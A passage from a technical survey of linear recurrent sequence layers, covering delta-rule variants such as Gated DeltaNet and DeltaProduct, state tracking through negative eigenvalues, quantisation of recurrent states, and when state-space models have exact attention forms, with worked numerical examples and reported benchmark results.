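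Schlag and colleagues applied the delta rule to linear transformers in 2021 and tested it on a task in which a key's value could change. Each sequence listed 40 pairs drawn with repetition from 20 keys and 20 values, and the model had to return the latest value of a given key. The additive layer failed because it returns the sum of all the values a key has had. A layer using the delta rule learned the task and did better than layers using two earlier update rules.

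In the smaller of Schlag and colleagues' two models, the delta rule lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 38.3 to 35.5, closing two thirds of the gap to softmax attention. The larger model reached 31.5, closing a little under half of the gap. The same rule held perplexity at 29.4 over whole articles. In that setting, Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a cache of earlier segments, had a perplexity of 65.5 with a cache as small as the delta-rule state and 30.1 with eight times as much memory.

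### Decay, erasing and writing

The delta rule clears only what the current key addresses, so content stored under keys that never come back stays in the matrix and keeps interfering. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) adds Mamba-2's decay. Its layer, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies the old matrix by a number α_t before applying the delta rule. Because the correction comes after the decay, the newest key still returns exactly its value when β is 1. Wang and colleagues point out that, up to a rescaling of the step size and the value, this is gradient descent with weight decay, a standard form of regularisation. Kimi Delta Attention replaces α_t with a diagonal matrix D_t of separate decay rates.

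In both layers, one number, β_t, sets both how much old content to erase and how much new content to write. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) separate the two in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, using an erase gate b_t with one number per key entry and a write gate w_t with one number per value entry. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with each rule, keeping the state size equal. The retrieval column below comes from a test that hides several key-value pairs in about 4,000 tokens of text and asks for one of them. The recall column averages six tasks on real documents.

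| Layer | S_t | WikiText perplexity | Multi-key retrieval (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | α_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ | 16.79 | 21.4 | 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | 16.40 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_{t-1} D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | 16.81 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S_{t-1} D_t (I − (b_t ∘ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (w_t ∘ v_t) k_tᵀ | 15.90 | 37.8 | 29.9 |

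The third token of the example shows what the erase gate does. With no decay, a fully open write gate and b_3 = (1, 0), the layer subtracts only what it reads through the first key entry, which is (0.6, 0). The new state is [[1.84, 1.12], [0, 1]], and reading it with key 3 returns (2, 0.8). The second coordinate, which came from the second token, is unchanged from the old answer.

Gated DeltaNet-2, the newest rule, did not win every test. On one with a single hidden pair whose value is hard to compress, it scored 31.8 percent at about 4,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6 percent. At 2,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 led by 89.8 percent to 54.2 percent. Gated DeltaNet scored higher on the longer text than on the shorter one, which makes the individual scores look rather noisy.

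Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a control that kept both sets of gates but only added to the memory, with the erase gate moved to the query. Its perplexity was 16.28. It scored 30.9 on the multi-key test, while the full rule scored 37.8, so the correction matters for retrieval. But the control still beat Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention on that test, which both have the correction, so the separate gates must account for some of the gain.

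A larger comparison used hybrid models that differed only in their recurrent layers. Each had a few full attention layers and 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. Average benchmark scores were 60.1 for Mamba-2, 61.3 for Kimi Delta Attention and 62.7 for Gated DeltaNet-2. The recurrent update evidently still matters when attention layers can look up any past token.

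### Computing the updates in parallel

As written, the delta rule is sequential, because each correction depends on the matrix that the last one produced. Training needs something faster. Within a chunk of tokens, let S_0 be the state at the start and let u_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) be the vector that the rule writes at step t. Then S_t is S_0 plus the sum of all u_s k_sᵀ up to step t, and substituting this into the definition of u_t gives

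u_t = β_t (v_t − S_0 k_t − Σ_{s<t} (k_sᵀ k_t) u_s).

The intermediate states have disappeared. What remains is a triangular system of linear equations, in which u_1 depends on none of the others, u_2 only on u_1, and so on. In the example, u_1 = (1, 0), u_2 = (0, 1) and

u_3 = (2, 0) − 0.6 u_1 − 0.8 u_2 = (1.4, −0.8).

After solving the system, the layer can treat the chunk as ordinary linear attention with the u_s as values. For the query (1, 0), the output is u_1 + 0.6 u_3 = (1.84, −0.48), as before. States pass from chunk to chunk much as in Mamba-2's algorithm, except that the incoming state is multiplied by a product of transition matrices instead of a single decay factor.

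That product takes little memory to store. Multiplying n transitions of the form I − β k kᵀ gives the identity minus a matrix of rank at most n, which the WY representation from numerical analysis expresses using only thin matrices built from the keys. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) credit the renewed interest in the delta rule to Yang and colleagues, who worked out how to train it in parallel. The same scheme works with the finer gates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues divide the keys by the accumulated decay and multiply the erase vectors by it, which leaves a triangular system of the same form. Their 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid trained at 38,000 tokens per second on one H100 processor, and its speed fell only to 36,100 as the texts grew longer.

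### How long content lasts

If k_t has length 1, the transition I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ multiplies the state matrix's component along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the components orthogonal to k_t unchanged. The transition's eigenvalues are therefore 1 − β_t, which occurs once, and 1, which occurs d_k − 1 times. Gated DeltaNet multiplies both eigenvalues by α_t.

Stored content that no later key overlaps with fades only through decay, so without decay it stays forever. Under a constant α, it halves after ln 2/(−ln α) steps, which is 69 steps for α = 0.99 and 693 for α = 0.999.

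Overlapping keys shorten these times. If later keys are random unit vectors, each one multiplies the expected squared length of the old content by 1 − β(2 − β)/d_k. With β = 1, d_k = 128 and no decay, the typical length of the old content halves after about 177 steps, and this time depends on d_k. With α = 0.99, overwriting cuts the half-life from 69 steps to about 50. Trained keys are not random, and a model that keeps using a few directions will preserve content stored along other directions for much longer.

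Eigenvalues describe a single transition or a repeated one, but they can be misleading for a product of different transitions. The erase gate in the example above has the transition [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 1]], which can make a vector about 15 percent longer even though its eigenvalues are 0.64 and 1. The transitions in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention never lengthen a vector as long as β and the decays lie between 0 and 1.

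### How errors in the state fade or persist

Suppose two copies of a delta-rule layer read the same keys and values, but one of them starts from a slightly wrong matrix. Both copies add the same β_t v_t k_tᵀ, so this term cancels in the difference E_t between their states, and

E_t = E_{t-1} A_t.

An error in the state fades exactly as stored content does. If the top left entry of S_2 in the example is too large by 0.1, the third token's update (with β = 1) turns the error into [[0.064, −0.048], [0, 0]]. The error's length drops from 0.1 to 0.08, and reading with key 3 returns none of it.

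*STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this recursion to compress recurrent states. A server must keep a separate state for each request. With Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, the states take up more memory than the model's weights at 70 simultaneous requests. Storing each number in fewer bits saves space but adds a rounding error ε_t after every token, so the accumulated error is E_t = E_{t-1} A_t + ε_t. Heads with slow decay should therefore accumulate the most error. Yao and colleagues rounded the states of all 2,304 recurrent heads to 6 bits and found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between a head's half-life and its accumulated error.

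They also measured how much the delta correction helps. In 32 heads, they introduced a single rounding error at step 256 and followed it for 7,936 more steps. In a comparison run, the layer computed each correction from the error-free state, so only decay could remove the error. The total squared error in the outputs was larger in this run than with the normal correction, by a factor of 27 for 6-bit rounding and 19 for 8-bit rounding.

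Naive rounding severely lowers scores when a model generates long answers. On seven reasoning benchmarks, with up to 65,536 tokens per answer, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 80.6 percent with 32-bit states, 71.9 percent with 8-bit states, 45.0 percent with 6-bit states and 12.7 percent with 4-bit states. On six benchmarks with short answers, 8-bit rounding lowered scores by only 1.5 points, as one would expect if errors build up over time.

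STEPQuant gives more bits to long-lived heads and keeps a few of the riskiest in 16 bits. It also fits separate scales to the rows and columns of each state. The model again scored 80.6 percent at an average of 6.4 bits, and it scored 80.5 percent at 4.6 bits.

An error's lifetime, which the transitions determine, is only part of the explanation. Its initial size also matters, and that depends on the spread of the numbers in the matrix. In a test on three benchmarks at a nominal 4 bits, the allocation by lifetime (including the 16-bit exceptions) reached only 12.9 percent by itself. Row and column scaling alone reached 74.0 percent, and the two together reached 84.7 percent, about the same as the 84.6 percent with 32-bit states.

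### Parity and negative eigenvalues

State tracking means working out the current state of something from a sequence of changes. The simplest case is the parity task, which is to determine whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. Mamba-3 solved it with half turns. A linear recurrence can also solve it with a single number as its state, starting at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are −1, −1, 1, −1. The final state is negative because the input has an odd number of ones.

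Positive factors cannot track whether the number of ones in a string is even or odd. On a string of ones, the update is h_t = a h_{t-1} + b with the same a and b at every step. For any a ≥ 0, each change in the state has the same sign as the one before, so the state either converges or grows without limit. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, starting from zero, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. A computer with finite precision soon can't use the state to tell an even count from an odd one.

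Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved this for transition matrices of any form and any fixed number of layers. At least one transition needs an eigenvalue that is not a nonnegative real number. The result depends on their assumption of finite precision. Without it, a state with a = 1 could count the ones, and the readout could check whether the count is odd. But the count would need more and more bits, and the readout would have to learn a function that alternates forever.

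The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so the transition matrix's eigenvalue along the key, 1 − β, is never negative. Grazzi and colleagues double β, which extends the eigenvalue's range to [−1, 1] without adding computation. At β = 2 the transition is a reflection, which flips the sign of everything the state holds along the key. They trained small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On parity, the change raised DeltaNet's score from 0.02 to 1.00. Extending the range of Mamba's decays in the same way raised its score from 0.00 to 1.00.

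Counting modulo 3 is harder. A real eigenvalue can make a state alternate between two values but not cycle through three. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires some product of transitions to have a complex eigenvalue, as a rotation does. Two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their keys. With keys 60 degrees apart, the rotation is 120 degrees, and three such rotations return the state to its start. On bracket-free arithmetic with a small modulus, the doubled β raised DeltaNet's score from 0.31 to 0.97, while the score of Mamba, whose diagonal transitions can only flip signs, went from 0.10 to 0.24.

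### Permutations and products of transitions

Some tracking problems depend on the order of the changes. An example is finding where ball 5 ends up after someone swaps balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The general problem with five objects is to compose a long sequence of permutations from the group S_5 (unrelated to the state matrix at step 5).

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that a fixed number of SSM layers cannot solve this problem for strings of every length if the transitions are diagonal or the same at every step. The proof assumes the widely held conjecture that two circuit classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth and gates that count their inputs. They can multiply a long list of numbers, which is all that a product of diagonal matrices requires, but under the conjecture they cannot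 compose a long list of permutations of five objects. The same limit applies to transformers. Tracking chess moves is at least as hard as S_5 if the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to.

This barrier differs from the one for parity, which lies within TC⁰. Allowing negative decays lets Mamba solve parity but leaves its transitions diagonal, and diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. Mamba-3's rotations have the same weakness, because they always turn the same pairs of entries. (Transitions whose order does matter have a cost on the attention side, to which the next section returns.)

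Merrill and colleagues also trained models on the 60 even permutations of five objects. One layer was enough at every length they tried for both a conventional recurrent network and a linear network with a full, input-dependent transition matrix. Transformers, Mamba and S4 (an earlier SSM with fixed transitions) needed more layers as the sequences grew. But they also needed more layers for a different group of 60 elements whose problem does lie in TC⁰, so the theorem does not explain every failure. Either these architectures cannot express a solution for that group or training does not find one.

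The delta rule overcomes the limitation of diagonal transitions by using reflections. For the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the transition I − 2kkᵀ is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps two columns of the state. When Grazzi and colleagues restricted the S_5 inputs to swaps, a single DeltaNet layer with the doubled β learned the task fully, while five layers with the ordinary β barely generalized beyond the training length.

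Permuting five objects can take four swaps, but DeltaNet makes only one per token. DeltaProduct therefore takes several gradient steps at each token, each with its own key, value and β. With n steps, the transition is a product of n factors I − β k kᵀ, and one layer can track permutations that move up to n + 1 objects. None of the factors can lengthen a vector, so the state stays bounded. Computing time grows in proportion to n.

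The two steps need different keys, because two steps with the same key would be equivalent to one. In experiments by Siems and colleagues, one layer with two steps learned the permutations of three objects, while ordinary DeltaNet needed three layers. They had proved that two DeltaNet layers suffice, so training again fell short of what the architecture can express.

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the form of the transition instead. Its transition is diag(w_t) − κ_t (a_t ∘ κ_t)ᵀ, where w_t holds a decay for each key entry, κ_t is a unit vector that determines what to remove, and a_t holds a separate removal rate for each entry. The update writes the new value under a different key. This transition can copy one column of the state over another, which I − β k kᵀ cannot do because it is always symmetric. For example, with w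 = (1, 1), κ = (1, −1)/√2 and a = (0, 2), the RWKV-7 transition is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], which overwrites the second column of the state with the first.

Copying is a key step in the proof that a constant number of RWKV-7 layers can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite-state machine can identify. An earlier construction by Grazzi and colleagues, which uses products of reflections and projections, may need a number of layers exponential in the number of states.

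The released RWKV-7 models have only part of this power. After observing unstable training, Peng and colleagues allowed only part of the negative eigenvalue range. Each rate in a_t stays below 1 and each decay stays above about 0.55, so when all the decays are equal and all the rates are equal, the lowest eigenvalue is about −0.45, while an exact swap needs −1.

The right eigenvalues do not guarantee success either. Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026), in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, trained two linear networks, each with negative and complex eigenvalues. One combined each state entry with its own past values and failed on permutations of three or more objects. The other mixed entries freely within small blocks and solved every permutation task up to S_5, with as few as 200,000 parameters. With the same limited training data, DeltaProduct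 with four steps failed on S_5, though it succeeded with more data. A model with low-rank transitions can express the solution but seems to need more examples to learn it.

There is little evidence that any of this helps with ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the doubled β. Overall validation perplexity was slightly worse, but perplexity improved on code and mathematics, where they had expected state tracking to matter. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave the erase gate of Gated DeltaNet-2 a range of 0 to 2 and found no consistent gain. WikiText perplexity was 15.95, compared with 15.90 without the change.

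## Where the exact equivalences stop

Delta-rule transitions can do things that decay cannot, such as swapping two columns of the state, but they complicate the attention form. With one decay rate per head, a layer multiplies the dot products QKᵀ by a single mask, and each key and query comes from its own token (or from the last few, with a short convolution). If every key entry has its own decay rate, the layer needs several masks. If transitions mix columns, masks are generally not enough unless keys or queries can depend on all the preceding text. Softmax attention has no exact recurrent form with a fixed-size state.

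### A mask for each key entry

Suppose each of the N key entries has its own decay, as in gated linear attention. The update is S_t = S_{t-1} D_t + v_t k_tᵀ with a diagonal matrix D_t, so every column of the state evolves separately. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Structured State-Space Duality*, use this to write the layer as a sum of N masked attention maps:

o_t = Σ_n Σ_{s≤t} L⁽ⁿ⁾_{t,s} q_{t,n} k_{s,n} v_s.

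Here q_{t,n} and k_{s,n} are the n-th entries of the query and key, and L⁽ⁿ⁾ is the decay mask for that entry. Each map has queries and keys of length 1.

In the three-token example, suppose the first key entry decays by a factor of 0.5 per step and the second does not decay. For the query (1, 1) at step 3, the first map gives the tokens weights of 0.25, 0 and 0.6, and the second gives 0, 1 and 0.8. The total weights are 0.25, 1 and 1.4, so the output is (3.05, 1). The recurrence ends with the state [[1.45, 1.6], [0, 1]], which gives the same output for this query.

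Hu and colleagues count about 4NTd operations for T tokens and d channels, and conclude that separate rates need no more computation than a single rate, up to a constant factor. That factor is large on current hardware. In benchmarks for Rochau's *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, one forward and backward pass with 128 state entries per channel took 119.5 milliseconds with the official Mamba-1 code and 9.6 milliseconds with Mamba-2's. Hu and colleagues note that nobody has yet written specialised code for their form.

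If no decay is ever zero, the keys and queries can absorb each entry's decays just as they absorb a single shared decay, so the N masks merge into one. In the example, the third key becomes (2.4, 0.8) and the query becomes (0.25, 1), which gives the weights 0.25, 1 and 1.4 again. Every layer of this kind is therefore mathematically equivalent to linear attention without decay.

On long texts, the query and key factors fall outside the range of 32-bit arithmetic, as they do with a single decay. With a decay of 0.9, the query factor after 1,000 steps is 0.9^1000, or about 1.7 · 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero, while the matching key factor becomes infinite. Their product is undefined, even though the true mask entry between neighbouring tokens is 0.9. Practical code avoids this by restarting the rescaling in every chunk, since over 64 steps the query factor falls only to about 0.001.

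### Counting new columns

The layer cannot absorb a decay of zero, because it would have to divide a key by zero. Hu and colleagues determined exactly which recurrences a single mask can express in general. For one text, let M again be the T × T matrix that turns a channel's inputs into its outputs. Column t lists the effect of input t on each output. Hu and colleagues call a column new if its entries from the diagonal down are not a linear combination of the entries in the same rows of earlier columns.

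By the theorem, a layer with state size N has a one-mask form with keys of length N and nonzero decays exactly when M has at most N new columns. If the mask may contain zero decays, M must split into blocks along the diagonal that hold all its nonzero entries, with at most N new columns in each block.

The proof relies on the fact that the entries of QKᵀ above the diagonal can be chosen freely, because the mask hides them. After the nonzero decays are divided out, a one-mask form exists if these hidden entries can be chosen so that the whole table has rank at most N. If a column is not new, its hidden entries can be filled in with the same linear combination that gives its visible entries, so it adds nothing to the rank. A new column always adds one to the rank, whatever the hidden entries are.

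Their counterexample is the identity matrix plus a single entry in the bottom left corner. For four tokens,

M = [[1, 0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0, 1]].

The layer returns the current input at every step, and at the last step it also adds the first input. A recurrence can do this with two numbers, one storing the first input and one holding the current input for a single step. But the first three columns are all new, and the corner entry connects the first token to the last, so no decay in the mask can be zero. With T tokens, T − 1 columns are new, so for 1,000 tokens a single mask needs keys of length 999, while the recurrence still needs only two numbers.

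The state size N limits how many items the memory can hold at once, while the number of new columns counts how many it stores over the whole text. A recurrence can clear an entry and reuse its space, but a nonzero decay factor never clears an entry completely.

Hu and colleagues present this as a recurrence with no attention dual, which is true if only one mask is allowed. The layer is still a sum of two masked maps, because the two numbers in the recurrence have constant decays of 1 and 0. Their example of a diagonal layer that no single-decay layer with the same state size can match also needs zero decays, because the masks would otherwise merge.

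The criterion is also sensitive to tiny changes. Changing the counterexample's decay from 0 to one millionth barely affects the outputs, but a one-mask form with keys of length 2 now exists. Its keys grow by a factor of a million per token and reach 10⁵⁹⁹⁴ at token 1,000. Mamba's decays are exponentials and never exactly zero, so its layers always meet the criterion in exact arithmetic, even if a computer could not store the keys.

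### One basis for every token

A transition that mixes columns may still be diagonal in other coordinates. Suppose A_t = U Λ_t U⁻¹, where Λ_t is diagonal and U is the same for every token and every text. The matrix S_t U then follows a diagonal recurrence with keys Uᵀk_t and queries U⁻¹q_t. Because Uᵀ and U⁻¹ are fixed, each new key and query still depends only on its own token.

Rochau uses a classical result from linear algebra to determine when such a U exists. Every transition the model can produce must be diagonalisable, and any two must commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention meet both conditions. RetNet and Mamba-3 also meet them if complex numbers are allowed, because their rotations always act on the same pairs of entries.

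DeltaNet's transitions do not generally commute, so in general no single basis diagonalizes them all. With β = 0.5, the key (1, 0) gives the transition [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], and the key (0.6, 0.8) gives [[0.82, −0.24], [−0.24, 0.68]]. Their product is [[0.41, −0.12], [−0.24, 0.68]] in one order and [[0.41, −0.24], [−0.12, 0.68]] in the other. Two delta-rule transitions commute only if their keys are parallel or orthogonal, or if one of the β values is zero. A model whose keys all lay along a few orthogonal directions would still be diagonal in a common basis, which is why Rochau excludes only nondegenerate models. The exclusion also covers DeltaProduct, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen models. Kimi Delta Attention contains Gated DeltaNet as the case of equal decay rates, so in general it has no common basis either.

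A model can also fail because a single transition is not diagonalisable. One example is the shift in H3, an early SSM language model, which moves each state entry to the next position. This failure is less serious because an arbitrarily small change makes such a matrix diagonalisable over the complex numbers, so diagonal models can approximate the layer's outputs on any given finite text as closely as desired. Transitions that do not commute, however, still do not commute after a small enough change.

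The lack of a common basis can also show up in the token-to-token weights. In masked linear attention, the tokens between a source and a later query affect the source's weight only through a product of decays. Swapping two of these tokens therefore leaves the weight unchanged, provided each key, query and decay depends only on its own token, not on position.

Suppose a DeltaNet layer writes its first value in full under the key (1, 0). The next two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with β = 0.5, and the last token writes nothing and has the query (0, 1). The first value then has a weight of −0.12 in the last token's output, or −0.24 if the two middle tokens trade places. Rochau proves that masked linear attention that maps each token separately cannot produce weights that depend on the order of the middle tokens in this way, or even approximate them arbitrarily closely, however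 many masks it has.

### Moving the recurrence into the keys

This result requires each key and query to depend only on its own token. Rochau shows that without this condition, every linear recurrence with invertible transitions is plain linear attention.

The construction is the earlier absorption of decays, with matrices instead of numbers. Let P_t = A_2 A_3 ⋯ A_t, with P_1 = I. Since P_t = P_{t-1} A_t, multiplying the update by P_t⁻¹ from the right gives

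S_t P_t⁻¹ = S_{t-1} P_{t-1}⁻¹ + v_t k_tᵀ P_t⁻¹.

The transition is now the identity. The new keys are (P_t⁻¹)ᵀk_t, the new queries are P_t q_t, and the outputs have not changed.

In the three-token example under the delta rule, with β = 0.5 for every token, the keys become (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 3.2), and the query (1, 0) becomes (0.82, −0.12). The scores are 0.82, −0.24 and 0.6. The rule writes each value multiplied by 0.5, and the sum of these halved values weighted by the scores is (1.01, −0.12), exactly what the delta rule returns.

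The third key now depends on the second token. If the second token had written nothing, the third key would be (1.2, 1.6) instead of (1.2, 3.2). In a long text, every key contains a product of all the transitions so far. Computing these keys requires updating P_t at each step, which is a recurrence with the same transitions that the rewriting was supposed to remove.

DeltaNet is therefore linear attention in this sense, but the same is true of every linear recurrence with invertible transitions, so we learn little about DeltaNet from the equivalence. If the query side may use the whole text so far, it could even compute the answer by itself and ignore the state. An equivalence helps explain a model only if it also restricts what the keys, queries and values can depend on, because matching outputs is easy without such restrictions.

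Forms with equal outputs can also assign different attention weights to the same token. The method for training the delta rule in parallel also turns the rule into plain linear attention, but it keeps the original keys and replaces the values with corrected ones. In this example, the corrected values are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.85, −0.2), and the weights are 1, 0 and 0.6. The output is again (1.01, −0.12), but the second token has a weight of 0 in this form and −0.24 in the other. With corrected values, the second token affects the output through the third token's value, which contains a correction for what the second token stored. How strongly the layer attends to the second token therefore depends on which values the weights apply to.

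The states also differ. The delta rule ends with [[1.01, 0.68], [−0.12, 0.34]], and the rewritten layer ends with [[1.7, 3.2], [0, 1]]. If two layers differ only by a fixed change of basis, one matrix converts every state of the first into a state of the second, and a linear classifier trained on one layer's states works on the other's after the same conversion. Here the conversion matrix, P_t, changes from text to text.

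Some rewritings of this kind are useful in practice. For example, Mamba-3's official code rotates the keys and queries instead of the state, which requires only one running sum for each pair of entries. The same rewriting for DeltaNet would require a full d_k × d_k matrix, often a singular or ill-conditioned one. At β = 1, the transition erases everything along the key, so it has no inverse. At β = 0.99, the inverse multiplies the component along the key by 100, and 20 uses of the same key give a factor of 10^40, which exceeds the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

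### Equal formulas, unequal numbers

Rounding causes small differences even between well-behaved forms of the same function. Hu and colleagues ran the recurrent and attention forms of a one-number SSM in 64-bit arithmetic with 1,000 random seeds, and the outputs of the two forms never differed by more than 10⁻¹⁴.

Models normally train at much lower precision. Rochau copied the weights of official Mamba layers into his own code and ran both implementations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The median relative difference between their outputs was 0.35 percent for Mamba-1, 0.14 percent for Mamba-2 and 0.43 percent for Mamba-3.

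Gradients can differ more. The gradients for the weights that produce Mamba-3's rotation angles are the most sensitive. Each angle stays in the running sum for the rest of the text, so its gradient collects rounding errors from all later tokens. Compared with a 64-bit calculation, the error in this gradient rose from 4.4 percent at 2,048 tokens to 26 percent at 32,768 in the official code, and from 1.7 to 11 percent in Rochau's code. Neither version became unstable in his training runs, but two implementations of the same layer will produce different weights during training, although the weights would be identical in exact arithmetic.

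### Why softmax needs a growing state

A recurrence of fixed size cannot reproduce softmax attention, even in exact arithmetic. Hu and colleagues use the example from earlier sections, in which the score of query i for key j is i × j. For queries 3 and 4 and keys 1 and 2, the scores [[3, 6], [4, 8]] have rank 1. After exponentiation, the block becomes [[e³, e⁶], [e⁴, e⁸]], which has rank 2 because its determinant, e¹¹ − e¹⁰, is not zero.

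The same holds for blocks of any size. Suppose some combination of m columns is zero in m different rows, so that Σ_s c_s e^{ts} = 0 for m values of t, where s runs from 1 to m. If we write z for e^t, the sum is z times a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. This polynomial can have m different positive roots only if all its coefficients are zero. The columns are therefore independent, and the block has full rank. For 4,096 tokens, the block that connects the first half to the second has rank 2,048, so a linear recurrence would need at least 2,048 state numbers per channel.

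Hu and colleagues also measured the rank of whole softmax matrices for random queries and keys, and found it close to T for up to 5,120 tokens. This says nothing about recurrence, because every lower-triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, including the decay mask. (For the same reason, the rank of N that they report for whole SSM matrices cannot be right.)

The rank argument does not fully support the conclusion that no recurrent network of fixed size can represent softmax attention exactly. It proves this only for states that are linear in the values. A nonlinear network with unlimited precision could pack any number of values into the digits of a single number. A different argument proves the conclusion for networks with a fixed number of bits. Suppose the first half of a text has distinct keys spread around a circle, and the queries in the second half are long vectors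 that point at each of these keys in turn. For each query, softmax attention then returns almost exactly the value stored with the matching key. The state at the halfway point must therefore contain all of those values, and a long enough text has more of them than a fixed number of bits can store.

According to Hu and colleagues, Sieber and colleagues wrote attention as a dynamical system in 2024 and also found that an exact recurrent version of softmax attention requires a state of unbounded dimension.

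These results do not rule out special cases. If all keys are the same, softmax attention is the plain average of the values so far, which can be computed from a running sum and a counter. The lay summary for the 2026 conference version of *On Structured State-Space Duality* accordingly makes the weaker claim that softmax attention "usually cannot be rewritten exactly" as a finite recurrent model.

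### Random features and distillation

A layer with m random features has an exact recurrence of fixed size, but it computes a different function from softmax attention. The difference shrinks as m grows for a fixed set of queries and keys, but for any fixed m, a long enough text can make it large. If n later queries each look up a different one of n earlier tokens, the table of softmax weights is close to the n × n identity matrix. By the same rank bound as in the retrieval test, the total squared error is then at least about n − m. With 512 features and 2,048 lookups, this lower bound is about 1,536, or an average of 0.75 per query. Choosing better random vectors cannot bring the error below the bound, which holds for every feature map with 512 features.

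Strong matches can require too many features even in short texts. The earlier estimate of 5,360 features for a 10 percent error was for a query and a key that both equal (1, 0). Doubling the length of both vectors raises the score from 1 to 4 and the number of features needed for the same error to about 890 million.

Distillation replaces the formula by training a recurrent model to imitate a transformer's outputs on a sample of texts. No parameter plays the role of m, so there is no limit in which the error must vanish, and the result holds only for the trained weights on texts similar to the sample. Distillation can still work well where an exact conversion is impossible, because a transformer may rarely need high-rank attention on ordinary text. A good imitation would then be evidence about what that transformer does with ordinary text, but it would not make the two architectures equivalent.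 Their outputs could still differ on a prompt that requires many separate lookups.

Similar loss is even weaker evidence, since two models can predict text equally well and make different mistakes. Rochau trained Mamba-3 and his own version of it separately, from different random starting weights. After a billion tokens their test losses were 3.2367 and 3.2335. The two architectures can compute exactly the same functions, but the close losses do not show that these two trained models compute the same one, or how to translate one model's state into the other's.

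## Attention matrices computed from state-space models

Unrolling a recurrent layer produces a matrix that researchers can study with the many tools they have for attention matrices. For a given text, the matrix lists the weight of each past token in each output. As the previous section showed, two forms of the same layer can give a token different weights, so a weight has a definite meaning only together with the vector it multiplies.

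### Mamba's hidden attention

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) unrolls Mamba-1 in this way. In the unrolled sum for one input channel, token s contributes to output t with weight α_{t,s} = C_tᵀ A_t ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s. These weights change with the text, as a transformer's attention weights do. They form an implicit attention matrix, so called because the model never computes it when it runs as a recurrence.

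Mamba-1's transitions are diagonal, so this matrix is a sum of N masked maps, one for each state entry. A Mamba layer therefore has N maps per channel, whereas a transformer layer has one matrix per head. Ali and colleagues compare Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model with 384 channels, with a transformer of similar size that has three heads. That is 128 channels per head, so with a state size of 16 the Mamba layer has 128 × 16 = 2,048 times as many matrices. Ali and colleagues put the usual ratio at about 100N, or three orders of magnitude.

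These matrices are closely related because all channels share B and C. For a given state entry, the channels' matrices differ only in step sizes and decay rates. In Mamba-2, the channels of a head also share step sizes and decay rates, so each head has a single matrix.

The entries aren't shares of a fixed amount of attention, because they can be negative and a row need not add up to 1. In the running example with decay 0.5, the weights 0.25, 0 and 0.6 add up to 0.85. A negative weight means that the layer subtracts the corresponding value.

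To compare Mamba with transformers, Ali and colleagues plotted the absolute values of each Mamba matrix, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This hides the signs and overall scale of the entries. The rows (0.02, −0.01, 0) and (2, 1, 0), for example, would look identical if each were plotted this way. They also warn that some columns that look active in their plots have little activity in practice. The visual similarity they report between the two architectures is therefore weak evidence.

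The same paper states a theorem that one Mamba channel can express every function that a transformer head can. The proof leaves out the softmax, on the grounds that softmax only normalises, so the proof shows only that linear attention is equivalent to a recurrence without decay. This does not contradict the result that softmax attention needs a growing state.

### From thousands of matrices to one heatmap

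Each layer has thousands of matrices, too many to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues adapted two methods that combine a transformer's attention matrices into one map. Attention rollout averages the matrices in each layer, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection (which passes the layer's input on unchanged), and multiplies the results across layers. The second method, Mamba-Attribution, also weights each layer's average by the gradient of the layer's output for the class in question and drops negative entries.

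Averaging attention matrices loses information. If one channel gives a token the weight 1 and another gives it −1, the average is zero, even though the token affects both channels. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, nevertheless average over all heads and layers to see which parts of a protein surface influence a docking model's output.

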